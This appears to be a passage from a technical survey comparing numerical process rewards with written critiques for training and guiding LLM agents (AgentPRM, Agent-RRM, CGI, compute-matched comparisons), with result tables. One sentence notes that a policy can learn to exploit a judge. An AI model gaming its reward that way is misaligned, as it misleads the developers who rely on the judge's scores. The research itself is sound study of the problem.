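Process reward models for mathematics assume that a step is either correct or not, which is often unclear for an agent's actions. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, score them by their effect on the task instead. (The earlier *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) uses the name AgentPRM for a different method.) The promise of an action is Q(s_t, a_t), the expected final reward after taking it. Its progress is the change since the previous action:

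Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

This equals the advantage if the environment is deterministic and gives no reward before the end. In a shop it only approximates the advantage, because the customer's reply can also change the chance of success.

Let M_t be the model's score for step t and Q̂_t the training target. The loss is

L = E[½(M_t − Q̂_t)²] + β E[((M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1}))²]

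with β = 1. Suppose the targets for steps 13 and 14 are 0.7 and 0. Scores of 0.8 and 0.1 are each off by 0.1, and so are scores of 0.6 and 0.1, so the promise term is the same for both pairs. But the first pair has the right drop of 0.7, while the second has a drop of only 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.04 in the progress term. That term adds no new information about the task, since it uses the same targets. It pushes an imperfect model to get the differences between neighbouring steps right, and those differences are what identify a bad action. Removing it lowered performance.

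Each target is a weighted average of the trajectory's final outcome and the model's own scores for later steps, with less weight on scores further ahead. With the paper's setting of 0.95 and no further discounting, the outcome of a thirty-action conversation would supply 44% of the target for step 14. The targets don't require Math-Shepherd's repeated rollouts. Labels from rollouts took 1.9 times as many tokens in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a game in which the agent moves objects around a grid, and led to slightly worse results.

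The researchers tested AgentPRM mainly by searching. In the widest search, a 3-billion-parameter agent kept eight partial trajectories open, proposed eight next actions for each and continued from the eight with the highest scores. The figures are success rates in per cent, or average reward for BabyAI:

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an expert, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
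| Rejection fine-tuning, no search | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Search, outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search, outcome label copied to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search, AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each environment had only about 100 test tasks, but the gains in WebShop and in TextCraft, the Minecraft crafting game, are large. With a weaker scorer, more search can lower the success rate. A smaller agent guided by an outcome reward model succeeded in 19.5% of WebShop tasks with the narrowest search and 8.0% with the widest, perhaps because a wider search produces more bad actions that the scorer rates too highly.

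Xi, Liao and colleagues also used AgentPRM as the reward for PPO in two of the environments. Training was more stable and scores were higher than with the other reward models. A shop that can't search through eight versions of a real conversation could still benefit from a policy trained this way.

### Agent-RRM: a critique and a score from one model

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, built Agent-RRM, a judge that gives both written and numerical feedback. Without seeing the correct answer, it reasons about an agent's finished trajectory, writes a short critique of the flaws and gives a score between 0 and 1. The researchers first trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 28,000 judgements by GPT-OSS-120B, then trained it with GRPO on another 90,000 examples.

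The researchers used this feedback in three ways. Reagent-C gives the critique to an untrained agent, which then tries again. Reagent-R trains the agent with the reward

R = R_rule + 0.3 R_model

where R_rule checks the final answer and R_model is Agent-RRM's score. Reagent-U uses the same reward but has the agent make a second attempt after reading the critique, and GRPO compares all the first and second attempts in one group. The trained agents work without critiques during the test. All the versions below start from Qwen3-8B, and the tasks require searching and browsing the web. Success rates are in per cent:

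| Version | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 |
| Untrained, second attempt after a critique (Reagent-C) | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 |
| Trained, reward for correct answers only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Trained, score added (Reagent-R) | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Trained, score and critiques (Reagent-U) | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 |

The table doesn't show whether the critique or the score matters more. Reagent-C does worse than Reagent-R, but its agent wasn't trained. Reagent-U does better than Reagent-R, and Fan, Feng and colleagues attribute this to the richer information in text. But Reagent-U also makes twice as many attempts at each training question, and the paper has no version that makes a second attempt without a critique. The gain from adding critiques is also uneven, at 6.8 points on GAIA but only 0.9 on WebWalkerQA.

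The results suggest that the two kinds of feedback can work together if the score has a moderate weight. On a mathematics test and on xbench, performance levelled off at weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and fell slightly at 0.5.

### The case for words, and its weak points

Yang and colleagues argue that numerical feedback carries too little information. A score can rank the actions an agent has already proposed, but it doesn't show how to improve them. A rationale can identify the fault and suggest a better action, and an agent built on a language model can read the rationale and follow it.

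A score can only rank the actions an agent proposes, so its usefulness depends on how often the agent proposes a good one. Suppose a critique takes 200 tokens and an action takes 50. With the tokens needed for one critique and one revised action, the agent could propose five more actions and let a scorer pick the best of six. If each proposal has a 30% chance of being good, at least one of the six is good 88% of the time, and a reliable scorer can pick it out without a critique. If each has a 2% chance, at least one is good only 11% of the time, and a critique that leads to a good revision even half the time is far better. Written critiques should therefore help most when an agent rarely finds the right action by itself, though this calculation leaves out the compute needed to read the conversation.

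Training methods such as PPO and GRPO multiply the gradient of each action's log-probability by a number derived from its score, so a low score for an invalid refund makes that refund less probable even if nobody states what was wrong with it. A written critique can't be used in this formula directly. The developer first has to convert it into a revised action, a target text or a score, and each conversion can lose information or add errors.

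A rationale may also name the wrong fault or be too vague to use, and a developer has to read critiques or have another model check them to find out how often this happens. Scores are easier to calibrate. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 70% of the actions it rates at 0.7 lead to success. A developer can test this on past conversations, correct the scale and choose the score below which the system should step in. The developer can test a written critic's verdict in the same way by recording the probability of "Yes". However, Vasudev and colleagues' experiment showed that good scores don't guarantee good decisions.

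The weakest assumption may be that the agent can use a critique. A correct critique can still fail if the agent misunderstands it, ignores it or drops a good plan in response. If a program picks the action with the highest score, the agent's reading ability doesn't matter. Zeng and colleagues found that critiques taught agents more than corrected actions did, but both are text, so the finding doesn't show whether critiques work better than scores. A policy can also learn to exploit a judge, whether the judge writes critiques or gives scores.

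### CGI's comparison of critics

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of words and scores for agents. Llama-3-8B proposed five actions at each step and received different kinds of help in choosing what to do. The numerical judge was DGAP, a discriminator trained to estimate how closely an action matches an expert's. The written critiques came from the agent's own model, from a prompted GPT-4o or from the trained critic. The figures are average scores out of 100, or success rates for TextCraft:

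| Agent and feedback | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, none | 13.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| Untrained, discriminator | 30.4 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Untrained, self-critique | 1.5 | 10.1 | 19.0 | 10.2 |
| Untrained, prompted GPT-4o | 17.8 | 33.1 | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| Untrained, trained critic | 56.8 | 68.5 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Fine-tuned, none | 76.1 | 32.9 | 46.0 | 51.7 |
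| Fine-tuned, discriminator | 74.0 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned, self-critique | 50.2 | 31.2 | 21.0 | 34.1 |
| Fine-tuned, prompted GPT-4o | 55.7 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned, trained critic | 74.7 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 62.2 |

The trained critic raised the untrained agent's average by 48.8 points, and the discriminator raised it by 11.0. The paper's text gives smaller gains, 42.89 and 5.09 points, which don't match its table. The difference of almost 38 points between the critic and the discriminator is too large to be due to chance.

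The untrained agent seldom succeeds alone, so its five proposals probably often include no good action for a discriminator to pick. The trained critic can suggest an action that isn't among them. It also learned from about 32,000 critiques that GPT-4o wrote while shown an expert's solution, so part of its advantage may come from knowledge of how to solve these tasks, which it passes on in its suggestions. A discriminator can pass on such knowledge only by ranking the agent's proposals.

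After the agent had learned from expert trajectories, the critic's lead over the discriminator shrank to 6.1 points. Nearly all of the remaining lead came from ScienceWorld, where the fine-tuned agent was still weak. The two were equal in TextCraft and differed by less than a point in WebShop, where the agent did slightly better with no feedback.

Written feedback was not reliably better than a numerical score. Self-critique lowered both agents' average performance. In WebShop, GPT-4o's critiques lowered the fine-tuned agent's result by 20 points, while the discriminator's scores lowered it by two. The quality of the critique and the ability of the agent therefore mattered more than whether the feedback was written or numerical.

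Yang and colleagues do not report a simple test that would isolate the value of the text. The trained critic grades every action, so a program could run the action with the best grade and hide the rest of the critique from the agent. This version would use the same trained critic as the original method. They also do not report a version that shows the agent the analysis but removes the suggested action.

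### Comparisons at equal cost

At every step, CGI's critic writes five critiques and the agent then writes another action, whereas a discriminator only reads the five proposals and scores each one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites one comparison in which judges that write took five times as long as judges that only score, and another in which they produced about 900 times as many tokens.

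Accounting for computation can reverse the ranking of the two kinds of judge. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared them on competition mathematics, counting the computation for both writing and checking solutions. Checking 32 solutions once with a generative verifier took about 76 times as much computation as scoring them. Much of that gap comes from model size, because the generative verifier had 32 billion parameters and the scorer had 1.5 billion.

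Picking the solution with the highest score gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote and 69.1% for a combination of votes and scores. At two modest budgets, such combinations beat the generative verifier by 6.1 and 2.5 points, because they used less of the budget on checking and more on generating solutions. The generative verifier did better only when the budget was larger than roughly what it takes to write 32 solutions. These thresholds don't apply to an agent in a live shop, which can't finish the same conversation 32 times and take a vote.

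A stricter test from November 2026 shows that numerical rewards can also take too much compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with step rewards from repeated rollouts, much like Math-Shepherd's. After the same number of updates, this model was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained by GRPO on final answers alone, but the rollouts took 91% of all the tokens the method generated. With equal token budgets, the model with step rewards got 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO, and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal processor time, the gap was smaller, at 7.8 points, because rollouts run quickly in large batches. Using only one rollout at each point narrowed the gaps to 6.8 points with equal tokens and 2.2 with equal time.

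Singh and colleagues' accounting method also applies to written critiques, though they didn't test them. Caddie's critic also learns from rollouts, so a comparison that counted only the critic's updates would leave out most of the resources used to train it.

Polezhaev and colleagues write that Caddie's results do not show language to be generally superior to numerical verification, and that a fair comparison would need matched inference procedures and compute budgets. For such a comparison, the scorer and the critic should start from the same model and learn from the same trajectories, with the same privileged information. Both should judge the agent at the same moments, and the agent with the scorer should get as many extra proposals as it could generate with the compute used to write the critiques. The budget has to include rollouts, annotation, rejected actions and the critique tokens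 the agent reads. CGI's results also suggest testing both a weak and a strong agent, because the answer may differ between them.

Polezhaev and colleagues note that scores and critiques can be combined. The survey recommends using a scorer that takes little compute for most cases and a judge that writes critiques for the uncertain or important ones. In the shop, a model could score all thirty actions, and the critic could review only the refunds, the exchanges and any action with a doubtful score.
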